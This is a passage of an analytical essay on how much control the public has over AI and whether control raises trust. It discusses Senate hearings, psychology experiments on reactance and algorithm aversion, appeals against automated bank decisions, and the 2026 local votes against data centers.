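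Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to change later and keeping alternatives available. A bank could do this by keeping enough experienced loan officers to take the work back from the software. AI is in some ways easier to change than roads. For example, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for most of its users in a day or two. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a bank can't quickly rebuild a department it has closed.

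AI may also leave little time between the early and late stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies.

### "AI is inevitable" in the US Senate

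Lawmakers can change a technology's course, so it matters whether they believe they can. Leach studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where the technology industry supplied more witnesses than any other group. She identified three ideas that witnesses and senators shared: that AI has enormous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are defending the country's values and interests by building it.

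William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can get the algorithms, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the scientists who testified, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter asking for a pause.

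Nobody can take back published algorithms, but Dally's argument doesn't show that nobody can limit the next generation of models. Training these models takes huge numbers of chips, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A government could regulate a few data centers much more easily than software on millions of laptops. It could also require the clerk's bank to review its refusals, whatever happens to the algorithms.

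Blumenthal's prediction that Congress won't pause AI also differs from the clerk's, which has no effect on the outcome. Because he chairs the subcommittee that would consider such a law, his prediction makes a pause less likely.

Leach argues that industry witnesses spread the idea of inevitability and that senators took it up. Her evidence shows that both groups held the idea, but not that one got it from the other. Senator Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally, an industry witness, used it at the third. Leach also didn't count how often each idea came up or trace its effect on legislation.

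She also points out that the industry contradicted itself by calling AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stifle it. The claims are compatible if regulation would stop only American companies while foreign companies carried on. In that case, the argument is about competition between countries, and an international agreement would answer it. Altman and Amodei both testified at these hearings, and by 2026 both supported a slowdown.

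### Pushing back, coming round or giving up

Psychologists have found that people respond to a loss of choice in very different ways. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when someone takes away or threatens a person's freedom, the person feels an urge to restore it, which he called *reactance*. In an early experiment, he and his colleagues led people to expect a free choice among several records, then withdrew one. People tended to find the missing record more attractive than before.

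People feel reactance only about freedoms they thought they had. The users who protested the sudden removal of GPT-4o had been able to choose it from a menu. The clerk has never had a say in her bank's software or Google's next model, so the theory predicts a much weaker reaction from her, even though she has more at stake.

Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons (2012) tested when people resist a restriction and when they *rationalize* it, meaning they talk themselves into liking it. In one experiment, people read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect, while others read that it would probably take effect but might not. Compared with people who read nothing about a law, those who thought it was certain viewed lower limits more favorably,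 and those who thought it might not take effect viewed them less favorably.

Laurin found a similar change outside the laboratory in 2018. People in San Francisco were more favorable toward a ban on selling plastic water bottles just after it took effect than just before, although they had hardly had time to experience it.

If people respond to AI as they did to speed limits, they could like it more when told it is inevitable and less when told they still have a choice. But the public doesn't seem to have rationalized advanced AI. Most people in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI, and most still wanted a pause. They may have thought superhuman AI was likely rather than certain, and Laurin and her colleagues found that people resisted a restriction when it was likely but not certain. People are also much more afraid of superhuman AI than of a speed limit.

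Nora Draper and Joseph Turow (2019) use the term *digital resignation* for the state of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage it, for example with vague privacy policies and settings that are hard to find. In a 2015 survey that Turow led, 84% of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. He counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

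In Pew's 2025 survey on AI, 57% felt they had little or no control and 61% wanted more. The share who gave both answers can't be worked out exactly from Pew's figures, but it could be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

| Response | What the clerk believes | Her opinion of the AI | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | She had a choice and might get it back | Gets worse | Protests or finds a way around it |
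| Rationalization | The change is certain | Improves | Goes along |
| Resignation | She should have a choice but can't get one | Stays low | Goes along |

### How resignation can look like acceptance

A company's usage figures don't distinguish satisfied users from resigned ones. Suppose two offices each have 100 workers, and 80 in each use an AI tool every day. In the first office, 70 of the 80 approve of the tool and 10 see no way to avoid it. In the second, 20 approve and 60 see no way to avoid it. If the managers made the tool optional, use would probably fall much further in the second office.

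Starr's accident statistics have the same weakness, which is most serious when people can't refuse. Leach notes that in 2024 Meta let people in the European Union, but not elsewhere, opt out of having their data used to train its AI. An American who kept using Facebook might have been content with this, hated it, or not known about it. Because Americans couldn't opt out, nobody could use opt-out numbers to learn which.

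Companies and researchers learn more about what people want when people have a real choice. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. According to early estimates by the analytics firm Flurry, most American users who saw the question said no. Many had used the same apps for years while being tracked, which advertisers could have taken as consent. Some who refused may have just tapped the safer-looking button, but even they had no strong wish to be tracked.

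For AI, the equivalent would be to offer bank customers a human decision at no extra cost and count how many take it. Surveys can also help if they ask people who use a tool whether they would rather not use it and whether they think they could stop.

### Whether worried people turn to politics or away from it

People who can't change AI as customers might try to change it through politics, unless they have given up on politics too. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers accounted for political and social differences. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy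 Democracy*, the survey was done in 2021 and the average answer on jobs was 3.16 out of 5, so respondents were on average only slightly pessimistic at the time.

Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some read about a future in which AI mainly replaces workers, and others about one in which it mainly creates jobs. In both countries, those who read about AI replacing workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take political action on future AI developments.

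Because the researchers chose which text each participant read, the texts must have caused the difference. But there was no neutral text for comparison, so the pessimistic text may have discouraged people, the optimistic one may have encouraged them, or both. Participants also only said what they would be willing to do. And the texts made different claims about jobs, not about whether anyone could steer AI, so the experiments don't show that feeling powerless makes people withdraw.

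The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* suggests that telling people that AI's course is still open, and that democratic choices can shape it, could counteract the loss of trust. The researchers haven't tested this. If Laurin and her colleagues are right that people resist what they think they can still avoid, the message might also increase opposition to AI. Someone who wants more public participation might welcome that, but a company hoping for acceptance would not.

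Other studies found that people worried about AI want more political action. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected AI to have a range of bad economic effects, such as replacing workers and lowering wages. These people favored policies to protect existing jobs and slow the adoption of AI, such as taxing and regulating it.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a made-up political statement about AI and automation. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to act on the issue. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

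The pessimistic statement warned of job losses but also promised policies to protect workers. This may be why it made people more eager for political action, while the story about lost jobs in the European researchers' experiments made them less willing to get involved. People can also want a law but doubt that they could help bring it about, as someone with low external political efficacy would.

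At the end of their survey, Battiston and colleagues also gave participants a link to a real petition on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign it, but only about 3% did. The gap looks like a collective action problem, since one more signature makes almost no difference, but it could equally be due to the bother of visiting another website after a long survey. Reading a statement that wasn't pessimistic lowered the share who were willing to sign by about three percentage points, so politicians who talk about AI don't necessarily get more people to act.

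### Organized refusal

Some people reject the idea that AI is inevitable and organize against the technology. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025), a debate piece in *Global Political Economy*, calls AI irredeemably harmful but still open to challenge. People with this view would not be satisfied with a right to appeal a bank's automated decision, since they object to the software itself.

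*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) covers a wider range of challenges and sorts them into the four types in its title. Its sources include a guide for writing teachers who refuse to use generative AI, websites that trap the programs AI companies use to collect text, and Masakhane, a community of African researchers who build language technology for African languages. They also include reports on towns opposing data centers and on the 2023 strike by US film and television writers.

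These actions give people different kinds of control. A teacher who refuses a tool controls her own use of it. Masakhane's members have some control over AI's direction, because they build systems that large companies might not. The writers stopped work for nearly five months and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. One writer who refused would probably have lost the job to another, much as OpenAI can ignore one cancelled subscription, but the studios could not replace thousands of writers at once. The strike also avoided much of the collective action problem, because the writers already had a union that could organize them and discipline members who kept working.

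## Which kinds of control raise trust and acceptance

The writers' strike won screenwriters control over whether they use AI, but that kind of control doesn't necessarily make people like the technology more. Researchers have mostly tested whether control raises trust and acceptance by giving people small amounts of it, such as the right to adjust a forecast or ask for a human. They can't run an experiment that gives the public control over the direction of AI. The closest real-world case came in November 2026, when communities in ten US states voted on data centers and rejected them in nearly every vote.

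### Adjusting an algorithm

Many people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers. It was published in a journal in 2018, well before most people had used a chatbot.

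In a study of 288 people, participants were more likely to use a statistical model's forecasts when they could make limited changes to them. They predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a math test, using nine facts about each student, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In one of the four groups, participants had to take or leave the forecasts as they were, and 32% chose to use them. That rose to 76% among people who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could make changes also predicted more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model.

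In a second study, with 816 people online, the researchers varied how much participants could change each forecast.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Changing a model's forecasts by 2 percentiles would reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles, even if every change were in the right direction. People still chose the model almost as often as when they could change its forecasts by 10 percentiles, and they didn't use the full adjustment allowed. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts but not necessarily a lot.

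The effect also held after people received unfavorable feedback about the model. In a third study, people made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had adjusted the model's forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to use it again. In a supplementary study, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the preference isn't specific to machines.

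The finding that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts has held up fairly well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bike rentals, with the option of using a model that was off by 80 bikes on average. About 51% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 74% did when they could shift them by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw charts of how factors such as temperature and time of day affected the model's forecasts, but the charts made no significant difference to how many people chose it. Only 97 people with charts were compared with 83 without, so the study would probably have missed any effect of the charts smaller than about 20 percentage points.

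Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) only partly reproduced the benefit of letting people adjust forecasts. They also let some people influence how the model was built. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the input factors did not. Letting people both adjust forecasts and influence how the model was built worked no better than letting them do only one.

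Unlike simpler forecasting models, today's AI agents can send messages and take other actions for their users, so a designer has to decide how often an agent should ask for permission. In the experiment behind *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, 450 US adults gave an agent real facts about themselves, including some they wanted to keep private. The agent then spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Some participants had to approve every message, some had to approve only those that another AI model flagged as possibly sensitive, and some could only watch.

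Among people whose agent knew all their facts, those who approved only the flagged messages trusted the agent about half a point more than those who approved everything. They also felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks of private information, despite making fewer decisions. People who have to approve everything may stop reading carefully. Trust was about the same whether people approved every message or none.

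The researchers attribute the extra trust to the feeling of control, but people may also have trusted the agent more because they found it more useful. The estimated effect through usefulness was as large as the effect through control and narrowly missed statistical significance.

In all of these experiments, only the users had control. The high school students whose ranks they were guessing had none. If the bank lets its loan officers slightly adjust the software's scores, the officers will probably trust the software more, but the clerk will have no more control than she had before.

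### The option of a human

Customers have partial control when they contact a company, because they choose to get in touch but the company decides whether a person or a chatbot answers. In *Designing AI to foster acceptance*, Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues (2025) asked 316 British people and 323 people from Arab Gulf countries to imagine dealing with their internet provider through an advanced AI agent. Each participant rated four versions of this scenario in random order.

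In some versions, customers could talk to a human instead, though they might have to wait. In the others, they had to start with the AI, which might transfer them later. The versions also differed in whether the participant knew people who had used the agent successfully (*social proof*). The table shows average scores for how much people thought the agent benefited them and society (from 0.6 to 8.4) and how much its risks and ethics worried them (from 0.5 to 8.0).

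| Version | British: benefits | British: concerns | Gulf Arab: benefits | Gulf Arab: concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.12 | 5.08 | 5.50 | 4.51 |
| Social proof only | 4.22 | 4.30 | 6.06 | 4.39 |
| Human option only | 4.58 | 4.14 | 6.45 | 3.99 |
| Both | 5.24 | 3.78 | 6.81 | 3.86 |

A human option improved both scores more than social proof did, in both groups. It raised the benefit score by 1.46 points among British participants and 0.96 among Gulf Arab participants. Alshakhsi and colleagues suggest that people in more collectivist cultures tolerate losing personal autonomy better. That may explain the difference, but the Gulf participants also started with higher scores, so they had less room to improve. They were also about eight years younger on average and more likely to have gone to university.

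The experiment probably overstates the effect. Participants read an illustrated explanation of both ideas before they saw the four versions, so they could easily tell what the researchers were varying. They also only imagined the wait for a human. Someone who has spent 40 minutes on hold might value the choice less.

The benefit score also includes a rating of how much people trusted the AI to make good decisions. Nothing in the scenarios suggested that the AI decided better when a human was available. People may have rated the AI more highly because they liked the company's policy, or because they minded the AI's mistakes less when they could avoid it.

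A human option is harder to provide at a bank. Suppose the bank lets applicants choose between its software and a loan officer, and most people with good credit choose the software because it is faster. The officers would then see mainly weaker applications, and the bank might start to treat choosing an officer as a bad sign. Applicants would still have a right to refuse the software, but doing so would hurt their chances of getting a loan. For the option to be useful, the bank would have to promise not to count it against anyone, and someone would have to check that the bank kept its promise.

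### Disclosure, appeals and the final say

In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI alone make decisions about people, such as those on hiring and parole. Acceptance was much higher when a person made the final decision, but still limited. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not decide. Even if everyone who would let AI decide alone would also accept it as an assistant, well under half of Americans would accept AI in hiring with a person in charge. For parole, 26% would let AI assist but not decide, which puts the total closer to a third.

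Disclosure is far more popular. About three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to say when they use AI to evaluate workers, make decisions about customers or assess students, and fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. Leaving things to the industry has much less support, since 25% wanted minimal regulation and 59% wanted strict regulation.

Disclosure gives people little control by itself. If the bank tells the clerk that software will screen her, she can avoid the screening only if she has another option. Disclosure may also lower trust. Alshakhsi and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which customers bought significantly less when they learned they were talking to a chatbot. A company that cares only about acceptance therefore has a reason not to disclose, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

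A preregistered survey experiment in Hungary gives better evidence on human involvement. Researchers asked 2,100 people how much they trusted hypothetical decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring, transportation and financial investments. Some read about decisions that involved a human, and others read about decisions supported by an automated AI system. People trusted the decisions involving a human more in every area except investment. They were less put off by the AI system if they understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

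The exception for investment probably doesn't extend to loans. An investment tool makes a decision on a person's behalf, and the person can usually ignore it. The bank's software makes a decision about the clerk, as hiring software does about a job applicant.

The Hungarian experiment varied whether a human took part, not whether the person affected could do anything. To give the clerk control, the bank has to let her initiate a step in the process, most obviously an appeal. Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, propose letting people appeal to a human after an algorithm has decided, because human involvement before every decision loses some of the algorithm's benefits.

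Suppose a bank gets 10,000 applications and its software refuses 3,000. A loan officer would need 2,500 hours to spend 15 minutes on each application. If one in five refused applicants appeals, reviewing those 600 files at the same pace would take 150 hours. The officer would spend that time on cases where the applicant thinks the software got it wrong.

Appeals also don't help people who never file one. If the officer reverses 30% of the 600 appeals, 180 applicants get their loans. If the software was wrong equally often about the 2,400 who never appealed, 720 of them lost a loan they should have had. The real number would probably be lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it would include some people like the clerk, who stopped reading before the fourth page of the letter. An appeal gives the most control to people who know about it and can argue well.

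Data protection law in the European Union already gives people some of this control. When a firm makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, for example to enter into a contract, it has to let that person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the score.

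There is much less evidence on whether appeals raise trust. In the British delegation experiment, people trusted the government less after reading that citizens had to sue to reach a human, but texts about other problems lowered trust just as much. A direct test would give half of a bank's refused applicants a real appeal, tell them about it clearly, and compare how both halves see the bank a few months later, including those who appealed and lost.

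### A voice in the decision

People who appeal a bank's decision and lose may still think better of the bank for hearing them. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1970s under the name *procedural justice*, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker staged legal disputes and found that people thought a verdict fairer when they had controlled how their side was presented, even if they lost. Researchers now call this kind of control *voice*.

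The two main explanations for why people value voice are that it could change the outcome and that being heard is a sign that the people in charge respect them. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated these by having students do a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer make any difference, and others gave none. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

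This is slightly alarming for AI, because a laboratory could run a public consultation, ignore every answer, and still seem fairer than one that asked nobody. But Robert Folger and his colleagues found in the late 1970s that giving people a voice can backfire when they still get an unfair result, particularly if they learn that others also think it unfair. They called this the *frustration effect*. The bank's appeal form would be unlikely to improve the clerk's view of the bank if all her colleagues had appealed and lost.

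A few projects have given members of the public a say over AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a list of principles for an AI model. Participants suggested principles and voted on other people's, contributing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The principles they favored overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, but put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to everyone.

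Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and math, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

In 2019, two 18-person citizens' juries in Britain each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions if that makes them less accurate. The jurors tended to prefer accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but for hiring and criminal justice they cared at least as much about explanations. People who have time to study the subject can evidently distinguish between uses of AI in ways that a survey question about "AI" misses.

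Neither project was designed to test whether taking part raises trust, and their effect on people who only hear about them is even less clear. About one American adult in 260,000 helped write the principles. The clerk almost certainly wasn't among them, so for the principles to raise her trust, she would have to believe that people like her took part and that the company would act on what they wrote. The experiment in which people most trusted imaginary companies that asked for feedback and used it suggests that this could work. The company would also have to keep using the public's principles, since it could train its next model on its own whenever it liked.

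### What voters did with control over data centers

Data centers are buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models and to provide most other internet services. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one of the votes went against data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

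Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while those in Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them outright. One community in Wisconsin will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down some added control by rejecting extra review requirements for industrial developments.

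In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development overall, and that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures. Mahoney connects the votes to a much older demand by Black environmental activists for a say in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities.

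A ballot measure gets around the collective action problem that makes a cancelled subscription so feeble. Nobody has to go first, because a ban binds the whole town once it passes. A single vote still rarely matters. If n people vote and the town is evenly split, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly

√(2 ÷ πn)

In a close vote among 4,000 people, one person's vote has about a 1.3% chance of deciding the outcome, and when 77% are on one side the chance is practically zero. But a few thousand people acting together stopped companies from building something, which the clerk did not achieve by cancelling her subscription.

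However, the votes were only about buildings, and no voter had a say in what the computers would be used for. A company that can't build in Piqua can build somewhere else, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centers. Some of the measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory. Still, enough refusals might make computing power scarcer and slow down AI labs.

It is unclear whether people were voting against AI itself or against the local effects of data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns. Other voters mentioned water and noise. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes polling which suggests that many people care more about how a data center would affect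 life in their community than about their power bills.

Opposition to data centers has also changed separately from opinions of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data center rose 12 points in four months, to 61% in the summer of 2026, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39%. If people opposed data centers mainly because they disliked AI, both figures should have risen.

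Americans' opposition to data centers does not extend to development in general. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a poll in which 46% opposed data centers in their community and 26% supported them, the lowest support by far among ten kinds of development. New housing had 58% support and 15% opposition. ITIF is a technology policy think tank that worries the US will lose the AI race if Americans keep refusing data centers, so it had no reason to exaggerate the opposition. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people say they know a lot about data centers.

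An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October found stronger opposition, though its questions were different. WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which carries ABC's story, reports that 66% opposed new data centers anywhere in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. The small gap suggests that most people who opposed a local data center also opposed building them elsewhere. Majorities of Democrats (81%), independents (76%) and Republicans (58%) opposed a local one.

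In the same poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. And 62% saw a high risk that people would become unable to make decisions without AI's help. Many people, then, find AI useful themselves but would still vote against a data center.

Citizens tend to get a measure onto the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the towns that voted weren't typical, and their results can't show how the rest of the country would vote. But in a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers, so the towns may not have been far from the state as a whole.

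More control does not always raise acceptance. People were more willing to go along with AI when they could adjust its forecasts or had a human alternative. A binding vote gave people more power than either, and most voted no. Polls had already found this opposition, but the vote made it binding.

Control might still raise acceptance over a longer period. Under the Wisconsin rule, developers have to persuade voters before building, perhaps by paying for their own power or limiting the noise. If residents then voted yes, that would be much stronger evidence of acceptance than a lack of objections in a town that was never asked, but no vote has yet tested this.

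### Feeling in control without having control

Companies that want acceptance could draw a more cynical lesson from these findings. If a 2-percentile adjustment works as well as a 10-percentile one, and people feel better treated when they can speak, even too late to affect the decision, a company might give people the feeling of control while keeping the actual control for itself.

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein argue in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013) that giving people more control over their private information can leave them more exposed, which they call the *control paradox*. In three online experiments with university students, reported in an early version of the paper (2010), they changed how much control students had over whether their information was published, but not over who could then see or use it. They found that people who felt more control over publication disclosed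 more sensitive information, even when the actual risk was no lower.

The danger is that people overcompensate by sharing more. Suppose a new privacy setting cuts by 30% the chance that any one fact about the clerk leaks. If she feels safe enough to share twice as many facts, the expected number of leaks rises by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4), so she is worse off even though the setting works as advertised. If the setting is fake, the expected number of leaks doubles.

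This risk is greater with AI tools than it was with most websites, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages. An agent that asks permission at risky moments might make users comfortable enough to connect their email and calendar. In the experiment with 450 people, people's sense of control and their actual vigilance both rose, but this depended on a second AI model to spot the sensitive messages. Users who trust an agent to ask will be least careful about the messages it fails to flag.

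The feeling of control still has some value, even when the control is fake. In the experiment with noise and shocks, people who believed they had little control also tended to feel helpless, and a bit of comfort is worth having when nothing can be done. A crosswalk button that does nothing harms nobody. But fake control does harm when a real remedy exists and the fake one keeps people from asking for it. These people are like the resigned users who go along with AI while wanting something else, except that they no longer know what they are missing.

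### When more trust is the wrong aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that "more trust" is a poor goal, because trust does good only when the people or institutions being trusted deserve it. If a bank's software turns down good applicants, raising trust in the bank would make things worse, because fewer people would complain.

In the forecasting experiments, greater acceptance was clearly good because the model predicted better than most participants, the researchers told them how large its errors were, and they gained by using it. None of this is guaranteed at the bank. The clerk doesn't know how often the bank's software is wrong, and the bank may profit from a mistake that leaves her without a car.

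One way to judge a remedy is to ask whether it would raise trust in a bad system as much as in a good one. Say the clerk thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank treats applicants fairly. If 90% of fair banks would offer a real human review but only 30% of unfair ones would, because reviews would expose them, then an offer should raise her estimate to 75%:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

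If the "review" is only a button that sends her letter nowhere, it costs the bank nothing, so 90% of each kind of bank would offer it. Her estimate should therefore stay at 50%, even if the button makes her feel better. If it rises, the bank has gained trust without earning it.

By this test, disclosure is worth requiring even if it drives some customers away. It is also worth requiring banks to publish how many refusals their reviewers overturn. If reviewers overturn half of the refusals that customers appeal, people should trust the software less until the bank fixes it, and the resulting drop in acceptance would be justified.
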